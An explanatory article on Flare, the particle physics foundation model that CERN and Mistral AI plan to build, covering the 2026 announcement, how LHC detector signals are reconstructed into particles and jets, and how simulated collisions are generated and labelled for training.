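# Flare, the particle physics foundation model planned by CERN and Mistral AI

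## What CERN and Mistral announced, and the terms needed to follow it

Flare is the reported name of an artificial intelligence model that CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva, plans to build with the French AI company Mistral. The model would analyse proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's ring-shaped accelerator, which is 27 kilometres around. Physicists currently use a chain of separate programs, each made for one step, to turn the raw signals of an LHC detector into a list of particles. CERN and Mistral want a single large neural network to do much of this work. They would train it once on simulated collisions, then adapt it to particular tasks. As of late 2026, the project is still at the planning stage.

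### The statement of intent

On 15 October 2026, CERN and Mistral AI signed a statement of intent, a declaration of plans to work together, not the release of a finished product. CERN described the aim in a press release that day as a long-term partnership on foundation models for scientific discovery, beginning with high-energy physics. A foundation model is a neural network trained once on a large, broad dataset and then adapted to many tasks. The main project is "a single pretrained Large Physics Model", which CERN also calls the first foundation model for collider physics. It would be trained on billions of simulated proton-proton collisions. CERN names four uses: reconstructing collisions, identifying the particles in them, flagging unexpected signals, and evaluating designs for future detectors.

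These tasks are quite different. Reconstruction and particle identification are daily work at the LHC, and a simulation supplies the right answer for every collision it generates. An unexpected signal has no agreed right answer, because nobody knows in advance what it looks like. A future detector has produced no data, so early judgements of its design have to rely on simulation. Good results in identifying particles would therefore be weak evidence that the same network can spot new physics or rank detector designs.

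Nikhef, the Dutch institute for subatomic physics, reports in its news item *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie* that the partners announced the agreement during the International AI Summit in Dublin. Sascha Caron, a physicist at Nikhef and Radboud University, gave a keynote there the day after the signing. He described automating the whole analysis chain as one process and argued that Europe must invest fast and heavily in its own AI infrastructure. CERN used similar language about European capabilities in its release, so the announcement had a political audience as well as a scientific one.

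Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) reported that the partners disclosed no timeline or budget. CERN's release does not describe the network's architecture or size. It also specifies no licence, though in it Enrica Porcari, CERN's chief information officer, spoke of AI capabilities that the physics community could share.

### Three easy misreadings

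The announced training set consists of simulated collisions, although CERN mentions in the same release that it has stored about one exabyte (a million terabytes) of experimental data from the LHC. Rochefort (2026), in *Le CERN et Mistral AI s'allient pour un « Large Physics Model »* on the French technology site Clubic, omitted the word "simulated" from the headline, which reads "trained on the LHC's collisions". Only simulated collisions carry truth labels, the known correct answer for each signal or particle, but a network trained only on simulations can also learn their errors. CERN cites the exabyte as part of what makes it a good place to develop and test AI. This leaves open the use of real data at some stage, but CERN does not promise to train the model on them.

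The word "replace" comes from the press. Reuters first wrote that the model was to replace "the specialised algorithms" that physicists use to reconstruct and identify particles, then changed this to "some specialised algorithms" in a fuller version about two hours later. CERN does not mention replacement. It says that machine learning has long been important in reconstruction, and presents foundation models as a way to build on those advances and learn across the whole chain. Inside IT's *Cern und Mistral entwickeln Physik-KI* (2026) similarly describes a model that combines several of the tasks in one system. Flare would not be CERN's first use of machine learning. Maurizio Pierini, who leads CERN's AI work, told Swissinfo that the algorithms behind the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson were "something like the great-grandfather" of today's AI. Reuters was not far off, since one network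 that does the work of several programs would presumably displace some of them, but CERN has not committed to retiring any.

The term "Large Physics Model" is used in two ways. Nikhef explains it as a physics counterpart of ChatGPT, fed with measurements, analyses, publications and theory, that helps answer physics questions. The network in CERN's release works on collisions, and none of the four uses requires it to read papers. People probably confuse the two partly because Mistral is well known for its language models.

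### The name, and what has come out since

CERN's release does not use the name Flare. The name appeared three days later in NEWSru.co.il's *CERN и Mistral разрабатывают специальную модель ИИ для изучения элементарных частиц* (2026), a short Russian-language report from Israel that gives no source for it. Six weeks later, Duncombe (2026) corroborated the name, writing it in capitals, in *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics*, a *Physics Today* article for which she interviewed Pierini.

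Her article gives the first technical figures. Pierini expects a complexity similar to that of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in 2020, and between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens, depending on the algorithm. A token is one unit of input to a network. In a language model it is a piece of a word, and here it is perhaps a detector hit, a track or a particle. The token figure is presumably the size of the training set. It fits the announcement, since a billion collisions at a thousand tokens each come to one trillion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so Flare's training set would be at least three times as large. That is modest for a language model in 2026 but very large for a scientific model. Caron, who has no direct part in the project, told Duncombe that CERN could build one of the biggest scientific models.

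Pierini also described two phases. CERN would first build a model of jets, the narrow sprays of particles that a single quark or gluon produces, and then extend it to whole collision events. He hopes the second phase would produce a description of each event that every analysis could start from, but he said CERN may never get beyond jets: "We will have a big investment to make, and maybe it doesn't work." The learning across the whole reconstruction chain that CERN described in its October release belongs to this uncertain second phase.

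The idea predates the partnership. At a CERN workshop in September 2025, Wuchterl (2025), in *Large Physics Model*, proposed a foundation model for data from CMS, one of the LHC's two large general-purpose detectors. The proposal had three levels: jets, then whole events, then the high-level objects that physicists use in their analyses. It set out a three-year timeline, requested three doctoral students and two fellows, and listed no staff as already available. It has no stated link to Mistral or Flare, but Flare takes the same step from jets to events. At the jet level, Wuchterl wanted to pretrain on unlabelled data so that the model would not absorb the mismatch between simulation and reality, whereas CERN and Mistral mention only simulated collisions in their October announcement.

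Wuchterl estimated that training would need between ten and a hundred high-end graphics processors for at least six months a year. A rough calculation suggests that this would be tight for the model Pierini now describes. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If "complexity" means GPT-3's parameter count, training on one trillion tokens would require about 10²⁴ operations, or about 30,000 days on a single Nvidia H100 chip at a realistic speed. A hundred chips running for six months a year provide about 18,000 chip-days annually. One trillion tokens would require more than one and a half times that annual total, and ten trillion more than sixteen times.

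CERN's own money may not close the gap. In his 2026 slides, *Towards a CERN AI Strategy*, Pierini put the request for the laboratory's entire AI programme at about 8 million Swiss francs a year for five years, and hoped to receive roughly half. Foundation models share one of the programme's eight work packages with particle flow, a reconstruction method. Pierini listed large-scale training of custom models separately, among ambitions beyond the current plan, and mentioned finding major AI companies as partners for such work. Thomas had already presented Mistral's models at CERN in 2025, a year before the signing, in *Building a sovereign system with Mistral AI*.

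### From a collision to a list of particles

The LHC drives two beams of protons around its ring in opposite directions, at almost the speed of light. The protons travel in bunches of roughly a hundred billion, and the bunches cross inside the detectors up to 40 million times a second. Most protons miss each other. When two collide hard, part of their energy turns into new particles, many of which decay long before they reach any instrument. An event is the detector's record of one bunch crossing. It contains one collision of interest and usually dozens of others, which physicists call pile-up.

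A detector like CMS surrounds the crossing point with layers, and each layer registers something different:

- The tracker, innermost, marks points along the paths of electrically charged particles. A magnetic field bends these paths, and the bend gives the momentum.
- The electromagnetic calorimeter stops electrons and photons and measures their energy.
- The hadron calorimeter does the same for hadrons, particles made of quarks, such as pions and neutrons.
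- The muon chambers, outermost, catch muons, heavier relatives of the electron and almost the only charged particles that get so far.

The following event is invented, far simpler than a real one and free of pile-up. A collision produces a Z boson and a jet that flies off in the opposite direction. The Z boson decays at once into two muons. The jet contains three particles (real jets often contain dozens): a charged pion, a neutron and a photon. Energies are in gigaelectronvolts (GeV); a proton at rest has a little under 1 GeV. For simplicity, everything flies out at right angles to the beam, and the pion deposits all its energy in the hadron calorimeter.

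| Particle | Tracker | Electromagnetic calorimeter | Hadron calorimeter | Muon chambers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, 60 GeV | track | faint trace | faint trace | hits |
| Muon, 45 GeV | track | faint trace | faint trace | hits |
| Charged pion, 25 GeV | track | nothing | part of a 40 GeV cluster | nothing |
| Neutron, 15 GeV | nothing | nothing | part of the same cluster | nothing |
| Photon, 12 GeV | nothing | 12 GeV cluster | nothing | nothing |

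The detector produces thousands of electronic signals, and reconstruction works back from them to the particles in the left-hand column. First, software joins the points in the tracker into three curved tracks. The momentum of each follows from p = 0.3 × B × R, where p is the momentum in GeV, B is the magnetic field in tesla and R is the radius of the curve in metres. In the 3.8-tesla field of CMS, a track with a radius of 22 metres has a momentum of 25 GeV. Next, software groups neighbouring calorimeter cells into two clusters, one of 12 GeV and one of 40 GeV.

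The next step is to match the tracks to hits and clusters. Two tracks line up with hits in the muon chambers, so these are muons. The 12 GeV cluster has no track pointing at it, so it is a photon. The third track ends at the 40 GeV cluster but accounts for only 25 GeV of it. The remaining 15 GeV probably came from a neutral hadron, which left no track, but could also be a measurement error, because a hadron calorimeter can easily be wrong by 6 to 8 GeV on a cluster of this size.

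The result is a list of five particles with their energies, directions and types. The photon, the pion and the neutral hadron fly close together, so they form a jet of about 52 GeV. If the muons fly apart at an angle θ of 123 degrees, a physicist can calculate the mass m of whatever produced them from m² = 2 × E₁ × E₂ × (1 − cos θ), where E₁ and E₂ are the muon energies. This gives about 91 GeV, the mass of the Z boson. An error at the matching stage, such as mistaking a muon for a pion, would have spoiled the calculation.

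### Neural networks, pretraining and fine-tuning

Neural networks suit problems like the doubtful 15 GeV. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. Here the inputs might be the cluster's energy, the track's momentum and the distance between them, and the output might be the probability that a neutral hadron is present.

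The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training adjusts the weights using examples whose answer is known. Suppose the truth label for an example is "neutron", and the network gave this a probability p of 0.2. A common measure of the error is −ln p, here 1.61. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next examples. Once the probability for this example has risen to 0.6, the error has fallen to 0.51. After enough examples, the network also does well on new clusters, provided they resemble those in its training data.

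Physicists have trained many networks like this, usually one for each task. In his slides *Foundation Models*, the CERN physicist Moneta (2026) lists the drawbacks: each network needs its own labelled data and computing time, and nothing one network learns helps another. He thinks this approach will not scale to the upgraded LHC, which CERN expects to produce ten times as many collisions from around 2030.

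A foundation model is trained in two stages. In pretraining, the long and expensive stage, the network learns a general internal description of a huge and varied dataset. In fine-tuning, users start from the pretrained weights instead of random ones and train the network a little further on a smaller dataset for one task. The part shared across tasks is called the backbone, and each task usually has its own small output layer. *WG1* (Golling and Heinrich, 2024) sketches this approach for particle physics. The network is pretrained on tracks, calorimeter hits and clusters, and muon tracks, and is then used for tasks such as particle-flow reconstruction, pile-up removal, sorting jets by origin and anomaly detection. In the invented event, one backbone would take in the tracks and clusters together. One output layer could then produce the list of five particles, and another could classify the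 jet by the kind of quark or gluon that started it.

A physics foundation model does not require a language model. It can start from an existing language or vision model, but the 2025 review *Foundation models for high-energy physics* mainly covers networks that physicists build from scratch for collider data. CERN's description of Flare fits that group best.

In *Foundation models for HEP*, Hallin (2025) defines a foundation model partly by the benefit of pretraining: after fine-tuning, a pretrained network should do better on a task than one trained on that task from scratch. Pretraining can fail to provide this benefit, for instance when the task already has so many labelled examples that pretraining no longer helps. This could happen in particle physics, where simulation can produce large numbers of labelled examples.

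Pretraining can take two forms. With truth labels, the network learns to predict the right answer, as with the neutron above. Without them, it can learn from the data alone, for example by predicting a particle that the training program has hidden, and this works on real collisions as well as simulated ones. Wuchterl proposed to study both forms. CERN did not specify in its release which Flare will use.

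## How detector signals are turned into particles today

CERN and Mistral want Flare to learn a chain of steps that begins with tens of millions of detector channels and ends with a short list of particles and jets. *Particle-flow reconstruction and global event description with the CMS detector* (CMS Collaboration, 2017) describes one such chain in detail. Neural networks have since been introduced for some of the steps, but their order is much the same. ATLAS, the LHC's other large general-purpose detector, uses a similar chain.

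### From hits to tracks

Tracking starts from hits, the points where charged particles crossed the tracker's silicon sensors. The CMS tracker described in the 2017 paper had 66 million pixels close to the beam and 9.6 million narrow strips farther out. An event can contain many thousands of hits, and a hit alone does not identify the particle that made it.

The software first looks for a seed, which is two or three hits that could lie on the same curved path. A method called a Kalman filter then extends the path outwards, one layer at a time. It predicts where the particle should cross the next layer, searches for a hit near that point, and corrects the path. Suppose the prediction is 10.0 millimetres along a sensor, give or take 0.3, and there is a hit at 10.4, give or take 0.1. The hit is more precise, so the corrected position lies closer to it, at 10.36 millimetres, with an error just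 under 0.1. The smaller error narrows the search in the next layer. Once the software has collected all the hits, a final fit gives the track's momentum, direction and origin.

Tracking can miss real particles or join unrelated hits into false tracks, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. The original CMS software required at least eight hits per track. It found 99% of isolated muons but only 70–80% of charged pions above 1 GeV, largely because many pions strike an atomic nucleus in the tracker before leaving eight hits. When the developers relaxed the requirements on hits and momentum, up to 80% of the resulting tracks were false.

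The solution was to run the search ten times. The early passes accept only the most reliable seeds, and the software sets aside the hits they use. Later passes can then use looser criteria, because fewer stray hits remain. This recovered about half of the missed tracks above 1 GeV and was twice as fast as a single search.

Particles are still hard to reconstruct in the cores of very energetic jets, because they fly so close together that their hits merge. In simulated jets above 1 TeV (1,000 GeV), the standard ATLAS software finds fewer than 60% of the charged particles, according to Giacalone's (2026) review of recent LHC work, *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*. An experimental ATLAS network finds close to 80%. The network is a transformer, which weighs each input against all the others, and it can assign one merged hit to several tracks.

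### From calorimeter cells to clusters

The calorimeters measure energy cell by cell. A particle that enters a calorimeter sets off a shower of secondary particles, which spreads over several cells and often overlaps with neighbouring showers. Clustering algorithms have to group the cells and divide the energy between overlapping showers.

CMS software looks for seed cells, which have more energy than any of their neighbours and exceed a fixed threshold. It adds adjoining cells whose energy is at least twice the usual electronic noise to form a group. If a group contains several seeds, the software treats each shower as a bell-shaped curve centred on its seed and divides each cell's energy in proportion to the heights of the curves there. For example, if one curve is twice as high as the other at a 6 GeV cell, 4 GeV goes to the first curve's cluster and 2 GeV to the other. The software then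 recalculates the centres and heights and repeats the division until the values settle, which gives a list of clusters, each with an energy and a position.

Two particles that land too close together produce only one seed, and so only one cluster. Deposits below the thresholds are left out. Before correction, the measured energy of a low-energy hadron can be 40% too low. A particle that hits a light sensor directly can also create a false signal that looks like a photon of up to 1 TeV. CMS removes most of these signals by checking the neighbouring crystals, since a real shower would have spread into them.

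Electrons need an extra step because they radiate photons as they cross the tracker and so leave several clusters. CMS used to group these clusters using a window of fixed shape, nicknamed the "mustache". According to *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS* (Sarkar, 2026), a neural network now does this. But *Physics Objects in CMS Run 3* (Seidel, 2026) still lists the mustache method for electrons in Run 3, the data-taking period that began in 2022, so the change may not be complete.

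### Linking tracks and clusters

Particle flow combines the tracks and clusters into particles. The software extends each track into the calorimeters and links it to a cluster if the path ends inside the cluster's area. If a track reaches several clusters in the hadron calorimeter, the software keeps only the closest link. It then identifies muons, followed by electrons and isolated photons, and removes the tracks and clusters of each before moving on to the next. This leaves the hadrons and photons inside jets.

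To sort these out, the software compares the energy of each remaining cluster with the total momentum of the tracks linked to it:

- If the cluster has more energy than the tracks explain, by more than the expected measurement error, the excess becomes a photon or a neutral hadron.
- If the two agree within the error, the software adds no neutral particle and takes a weighted average of the measurements.
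- If the cluster has far too little energy, the software searches for a muon that it missed earlier, or for a false track.

In the invented jet, the extra 15 GeV is well above the expected error of about 8 GeV, so the software adds a neutral hadron beside the pion. If the neutron had carried only 6 GeV, the cluster would have held 31 GeV, with an expected error of almost 7 GeV. The software would then have listed a 25 GeV pion and no neutron.

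Another typical error occurs because, in the region that the tracker covers, the software deliberately labels every electromagnetic cluster without a track as a photon. This label is usually right, since photons carry about 25% of a jet's energy, while neutral hadrons leave only about 3% of the jet's energy in the electromagnetic calorimeter. When the label is wrong, the software still applies the correction for photons, so its energy estimate is 20–40% too low.

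Despite such errors, particle flow measures jets much better than the calorimeters can alone. On average, charged particles carry 65% of a jet's energy, photons 25% and neutral hadrons 10%. If, for example, the hadron calorimeter's error in GeV were the square root of the energy, measuring a whole 100 GeV jet with it would give an error of √100, or 10 GeV. Particle flow would use it only for the 10 GeV of neutral hadrons, with an error of √10, or about 3.2 GeV. The tracker measures the charged particles to about 1%, which adds at most 0.65 GeV, and the electromagnetic calorimeter measures the photons to about 0.2 GeV. Independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, so the total remains about 3.2 GeV. This calculation assumes that every link is correct, so the improvement for real jets is smaller.

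### Removing pile-up and building jets

The particle list still includes particles from every collision in the bunch crossing. In Run 3 there are about 60 collisions per crossing on average, according to Seidel. The software traces the tracks back to their starting points and selects one collision as the interesting one. It usually selects the collision whose tracks have the largest sum of squared transverse momenta, as *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) explains. Transverse momentum is the part of the momentum at right angles to the beam.

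Charged particles from the other collisions are easy to discard because their tracks start elsewhere. Neutral particles leave no track, so CMS now uses a method called PUPPI, which gives each particle a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its momentum by that weight. A photon surrounded by charged particles from the chosen collision gets a weight near 1, while one surrounded by pile-up particles gets a weight near 0. At a weight of 0.25, an 8 GeV photon counts as 2 GeV. The method can therefore reduce the momentum of an isolated photon from the chosen collision, or keep a pile-up photon that lands inside a jet.

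ATLAS also removes whole jets that appear to come from pile-up. In simulation, its filter wrongly removes 8% of the jets from the chosen collision. The task will be harder at the upgraded LHC, where Sarkar expects up to 200 pile-up collisions per crossing.

Both experiments build jets with the anti-k<sub>T</sub> algorithm. For each pair of particles i and j, it calculates a distance

d<sub>ij</sub> = min(1/p<sub>i</sub>², 1/p<sub>j</sub>²) × (Δ/R)²

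where p is the transverse momentum in GeV, Δ is the angular separation and R is a chosen radius, usually 0.4. Each particle also has a value of its own, d<sub>i</sub> = 1/p<sub>i</sub>². The algorithm looks for the smallest number in the event. If this belongs to a pair, it merges the two particles. If it belongs to a single particle, that particle, with everything already merged into it, is a finished jet. The process repeats until nothing is left.

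Suppose the pion and the neutron in the invented jet are 0.1 apart, and the 12 GeV photon is 0.2 from both. The distance between the pion and the neutron is (1/25²) × (0.1/0.4)² = 0.0001, the smallest in the event, so they merge into a 40 GeV object. That object's distance to the photon is about 0.00016, less than its own value of about 0.0006, so the photon joins it and completes the 52 GeV jet.

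The fixed radius typically causes two kinds of failure. A quark may emit a gluon at a wide angle, and the gluon then forms a separate jet. Two quarks from a fast-moving Higgs boson may also end up in the same jet, so CMS also builds jets with a radius of 0.8 for such cases. Finally, physicists correct the jet energies, first using simulation and then using real collisions.

### Identifying particles and the quark behind a jet

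Linking gives only rough particle types, so further programs refine them. Some separate true muons and electrons from hadrons that resemble them. Others look for tau leptons, heavy relatives of the electron that often decay into a few hadrons, which look like a narrow jet. Programs called taggers identify the origin of a jet.

Jets from bottom quarks, or b-jets, are particularly valuable because the Higgs boson decays most often into these quarks. A bottom quark forms a hadron that lives for about 1.5 trillionths of a second, long enough to travel a few millimetres or more, so the tracks from its decay do not point back to the collision. Charm quarks leave a similar but weaker sign, so c-jets are easy to mistake for b-jets. Gluon jets are wider than quark jets and contain more particles. According to *Classifying hadronic objects in ATLAS with ML/AI algorithms* (2026), older ATLAS taggers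 used little more than the number of tracks and their spread to tell gluon jets from quark jets.

ATLAS used to tag b-jets in two stages. Specialised programs searched for displaced tracks and decay points, then a neural network (DL1d in the latest version) combined their results. The current tagger, GN2, is a single transformer with about 2.3 million parameters. It takes the jet's energy and direction and up to 40 tracks, and outputs four probabilities: that the jet came from a bottom quark, a charm quark, a tau, or a lighter quark or gluon.

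Physicists judge a tagger by its rejection, which is the number of unwanted jets it receives for each one it accepts. In collision data, with the threshold set to accept 70% of b-jets, GN2 has 1.8 times the light-jet rejection of DL1d and 3.5 times the c-jet rejection, so it accepts about 29 c-jets for every 100 that DL1d accepts. For light-jet rejection, *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (2026) reports a factor of two improvement over DL1d, and *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) reports a factor of about five over an older tagger, DL1r. These factors depend on the older tagger, the threshold, and whether the jets are real or simulated. The collision-data result is the most reliable guide to what an analysis gains.

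CMS's newest tagger for recorded data, UParT, is also a transformer. In the trigger, which selects events while the collisions are happening, a network named ParticleNet has been the standard b-tagger since 2023, according to *Optimizing b-Jet Performance in the CMS High-Level Trigger with Run-3 Data* (2026).

| Task | Newer method | Older method | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b-jets, ATLAS | GN3 (in development) | GN2 | 1.8 times the c-jet rejection and 2.3 times the light-jet rejection, in simulation | Giacalone |
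| b-jets in the trigger, CMS | ParticleNet | DeepJet | about 10–15% higher b-jet efficiency at the same error rate | *Optimizing b-Jet Performance* |
| Taus, CMS | DeepTau 2.5 | DeepTau 2.1 | 30–50% lower chance of mistaking a jet for a tau | Seidel |
| Fast-moving top quarks, CMS | ParticleNet and ParT | DeepAK8 | up to 10 times the background rejection | Seidel |
| Jet energy, CMS | estimate by the tagger network | standard corrections | up to 20% better resolution | Seidel |

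GN3 also has separate categories for strange-quark, up- or down-quark, and gluon jets. *Multi-task, Multi-modal Transformers for Jet Flavour Tagging in ATLAS* (Froch, 2026) reports that GN3 accepts 5.2 percentage points more b-jets at the same rejection as before.

Larger training sets also help. Giacalone describes an ATLAS study that trained a tagger with 86 million parameters on 7.7 billion simulated jets. Its rejection was up to 1.8 times higher for c-jets, and 1.4 times higher for light jets, than that of a 12-million-parameter tagger trained on 417 million jets. This is encouraging for Flare, which CERN and Mistral plan to train on billions of collisions. The study gives less support to a very large network, because its fit indicates that ten times as much computing is best used on about eight times as many jets and a network only a quarter larger. GPT-3, Pierini's comparison for Flare,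 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the larger ATLAS tagger. However, ATLAS studied a single task and included the computing needed to run the tagger repeatedly, which favours small networks. A model for many tasks might justify a larger network.

### The case for a single network

Each step passes on a summary, and later steps usually work only from that summary. In *Machine-learned particle flow as a foundation model for collider physics*, Mokhtar, Pata and colleagues (2026) call the traditional chain "modular and disconnected". They argue that once the particle list exists, much of the detail in the detector signals is inaccessible, and physicists have to restore what they need by hand.

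ATLAS ran into this problem with its new quark/gluon tagger. Close to the beam line, beyond the reach of the tracker, one particle on the list can represent a large patch of the calorimeter. The developers also gave the tagger finer calorimeter readings, about 21 for each listed particle in this region. *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger* (2025) credits these readings with much of the tagger's advantage there. GN3 also uses extra information, from neutral particles and a looser selection of tracks, but ATLAS changed the network at the same time, so this information may explain only part of its gain. In simulation, Mokhtar and colleagues improved results on three later tasks by adding the internal description from a learned version of particle flow to the usual particle list.

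Errors in one step also carry into later steps. If the tracker misses a fifth of the charged energy in the 100 GeV jet, the hadron calorimeter has to measure 23 GeV instead of 10, and its error grows from 3.2 to 4.8 GeV. The CMS Collaboration likewise estimates that a tracking inefficiency of 20% worsens the resolution by about 50%. Tracking errors also affect taggers such as GN2, which cannot use a track that an earlier program failed to find. GN2 performs worse above about 200 GeV, partly because tracking is poorer in dense jets.

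Training one network could also tune every stage for the final result. CMS developers chose the clustering thresholds using simulated photons, pions, kaons and jets, without considering how well a tagger would later perform. Giacalone points out that the rules for linking tracks to clusters need extensive retuning whenever the detector's layout changes. GN2 uses joint training on a small scale, since it also learns to predict where each track came from and which tracks share a starting point. When ATLAS switched off both extra tasks, GN2's rejection fell by up to 30%.

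Combining tasks may help with more than single jets. According to *Recent advancements in the tau reconstruction and identification techniques in CMS* (2025), CMS now tags taus and other jets with the same network, partly so that the network can learn how one identification affects another. *PanopTag* (Qureshi, 2026) proposes tagging all the jets in an event together, because tagging each jet separately ignores overlaps between jets and the rest of the collision.

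These results come from the later part of the chain. GN2 still relies on standard tracking, and the learned particle flow that Mokhtar and colleagues used starts from finished tracks and clusters. The results are good evidence for Flare's first phase, the model of jets, but much weaker evidence that one network should handle the whole chain from the first hit onwards.

### The case for separate steps

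Tracks, clusters and jets have physical meanings, so physicists can test each step separately. For example, neutral pions decay into two photons, so CMS checked its photon clusters by combining them in pairs and found a peak at the pion's known mass. If the peak had been missing or misplaced, physicists would have looked for a fault in the clusters or their calibration and had no reason to suspect the b-tagger.

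Separate steps also make it easier to change one part. When ParticleNet became the standard b-tagger in the CMS trigger, physicists had to validate it and measure its efficiency, but they did not have to recalibrate the calorimeters. Updating a single network that performs every step could alter all its outputs, including those that nobody meant to change.

Perhaps the strongest argument for software built from explicit rules is that developers can repair it one fault at a time. In the first LHC data, CMS physicists examined events that seemed to be missing an unexpectedly large amount of momentum. Such events can be a sign of new particles, but many of these came from faults in the particle-flow software, in the programs that supplied it, or in the detector itself. The team could fix each fault where it arose. For example, when a charged hadron reaches the muon chambers, the software mistakes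 it for a muon and then turns its calorimeter energy into a neutral hadron that never existed. If both supposed particles exceed 100 GeV, CMS now deletes the neutral hadron and relabels the muon as a charged hadron, provided this at least halves the missing momentum. Developers can read, test or remove such a rule. To correct the same mistake in a large network, they would probably have to retrain it and then check that nothing else had become worse.

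Designers can still keep some of this openness in a single network by training it to give intermediate results. GN2's extra tasks let physicists see which tracks it groups together. The ATLAS Collaboration compared those groups with the output of a conventional program and with the simulated truth, and GN2 found more of the real decay points than the conventional program did. Physicists can spot a mistake in GN2's outputs, but they cannot replace only the part of the network that made it.

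## How simulated collisions are made and labelled for training

Simulation runs in the opposite direction to reconstruction, starting with a few quarks and gluons and ending with the electronic signals that a detector would record. According to *Software and computing for Run 3 of the ATLAS experiment* (2024), ATLAS generated 224.4 billion events for Run 2, the data-taking period from 2015 to 2018, and passed 68.4 billion of them through a detector simulation. The "billions" that CERN and Mistral want for Flare are modest by comparison.

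### One event, stage by stage

A program called an event generator first calculates the hard collision, in which a quark or gluon from one proton meets one from the other. The program picks an outcome at random, using the probabilities given by quantum theory. In the invented event with a Z boson and a jet, the outcome is a 52 GeV quark and a Z boson that decays into muons of 60 and 45 GeV. This stage supplies the broadest labels in a training set, which are the type of process and the kind of quark that produced the jet.

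In the next step, the shower, the quark radiates gluons, which radiate or split in turn until their energies fall to roughly 1 GeV. The quarks and gluons then bind into hadrons. Nobody can calculate this step exactly, so generators use models with parameters that physicists tune to measurements. Unstable hadrons decay, and the jet ends up as a charged pion, a neutron and a photon. A reconstruction network should find these three particles and the two muons. ATLAS often uses MadGraph or Powheg to calculate the hard collision, and Pythia or Herwig to simulate the later steps.

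Geant4, a software toolkit that almost every particle physics experiment uses, then carries the particles through a model of the detector in small steps. At each step it determines at random whether a particle scatters, loses energy, decays or creates new particles, which it also follows. The model has to be very detailed. In ATLAS, it even matters where the coolant turns from liquid to gas, because particles strike atomic nuclei more often in the denser liquid. Older ATLAS simulations left out hits from bottom hadrons that crossed a sensor before decaying, which matters for b-tagging, but newer ones include them. Geant4 outputs a list of energy deposits, with their positions and times, and a record of the particles that caused them.

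Digitisation turns these deposits into electronic signals. In the ATLAS silicon strips, every 3.63 electronvolts of deposited energy frees one electron. The software moves the charge to the strips, adds electronic noise and interference between neighbouring strips, and keeps a strip only if its charge exceeds one femtocoulomb, which is about 6,200 electrons, or 23,000 electronvolts of deposited energy. The result has the same form as real data, so physicists can run the usual reconstruction software on it. The inputs in a training set can therefore be raw signals, tracks and clusters, or reconstructed particles.

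Simulating up to 200 extra collisions, known as pile-up, afresh for every event would take a great deal of computing, so all the LHC experiments reuse simulated pile-up (*The Critical Importance of Software for HEP*, 2025). Elitez, Gessinger and colleagues warn in *ColliderML* (2025) that networks that read detector signals might memorise the reused hits, which could appear tens or hundreds of times, although researchers have yet to show this thoroughly. For their public dataset, also called ColliderML, they generated about 200 million pile-up collisions for one million events and used each collision only once. At that rate, a billion events would need 200 billion pile-up collisions.

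### Truth labels and their limits

Simulation software can record the whole history of an event, so it can attach truth labels at every level, from the physics process down to individual detector hits. Real collisions come with no such record, so physicists can only estimate the probability that a real jet came from a bottom quark.

Few other sciences that train large models have labels on this scale. *Open LHC Monte Carlo Event Generation* (Bothmann, Butterworth and colleagues, 2026) points out that most fields lack sufficiently realistic simulations and pretrain almost entirely on real data. Labels in those fields often come from people, such as radiologists who mark tumours on scans. Particle physicists can produce billions of labels, so they can test on very large datasets whether pretraining without labels is better than training directly with labels.

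Some labels are still ambiguous. Suppose the pion leaves 6 GeV and the neutron 2 GeV in the same calorimeter cell. Labelling the cell by its largest contributor assigns all 8 GeV to the pion, which trains the network to leave out part of the neutron's energy. A label of 75% pion and 25% neutron keeps that information, but the network then has to predict shares instead of a single particle. ColliderML lists every contributor to each cell that passes its cuts, with its share of the energy, so users can choose either kind of label. For each reconstructed track, it gives only the particle that best matches the track's hits.

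If a pion strikes a nucleus in the tracker, the fragments leave their own hits, and a label could name either the fragment or the pion. The simulation software that Elitez and colleagues used normally discards most such fragments and assigns their hits to a few ancestors. They changed it to keep every particle that leaves energy in a sensor. They also applied cuts on energy and time in the calorimeters, which removed about 90% of the particle contributions and 60% of the cells with hits. A particle whose entire signal is removed by such cuts is still in the truth record, so designers must decide whether to penalize a network for missing it.

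Even the particle assigned to a jet can depend on convention. If a gluon splits into two bottom quarks during the shower, the resulting jet could count as either a gluon jet or a b-jet. Bothmann and colleagues note that identifying "the top quark" in the record of a top-quark event is not trivial, because the record represents a quantum process as a series of branchings. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation model for particle collision data analysis*, call simulation labels "unambiguous". The word fits the process label, one of the main labels they used in pretraining. It fits labels for individual detector signals less well, and Flare would have to handle those signals to learn the whole reconstruction chain.

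### Full and fast simulation

In full simulation, where Geant4 follows every particle, simulating the calorimeter showers takes most of the time. ATLAS's fast simulation, AtlFast3, keeps Geant4 for the tracker but replaces most calorimeter showers with formulas and neural networks fitted to Geant4 results. *AtlFast3* (2021) reports that the fast simulation takes an average of 32 seconds to simulate an event with a pair of top quarks, compared with 167 seconds for Geant4. Its results agree with full simulation to within a few percent for most quantities that physicists use. ATLAS makes about half of its Run 3 simulation with AtlFast3.

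Delphes, a program popular with researchers outside the experiments, simplifies much more. It starts from the generator's particles, drops some at random to imitate missed tracks, and shifts the energies of the others by a random measurement error. The 25 GeV pion might come out at 25.2 GeV. Elitez and colleagues point out that Delphes cannot produce realistic energy deposits in the tracker and calorimeters. It can therefore provide training data for a model that starts from lists of particles, such as the jet model planned as Flare's first phase, but not for one that learns tracking or clustering.

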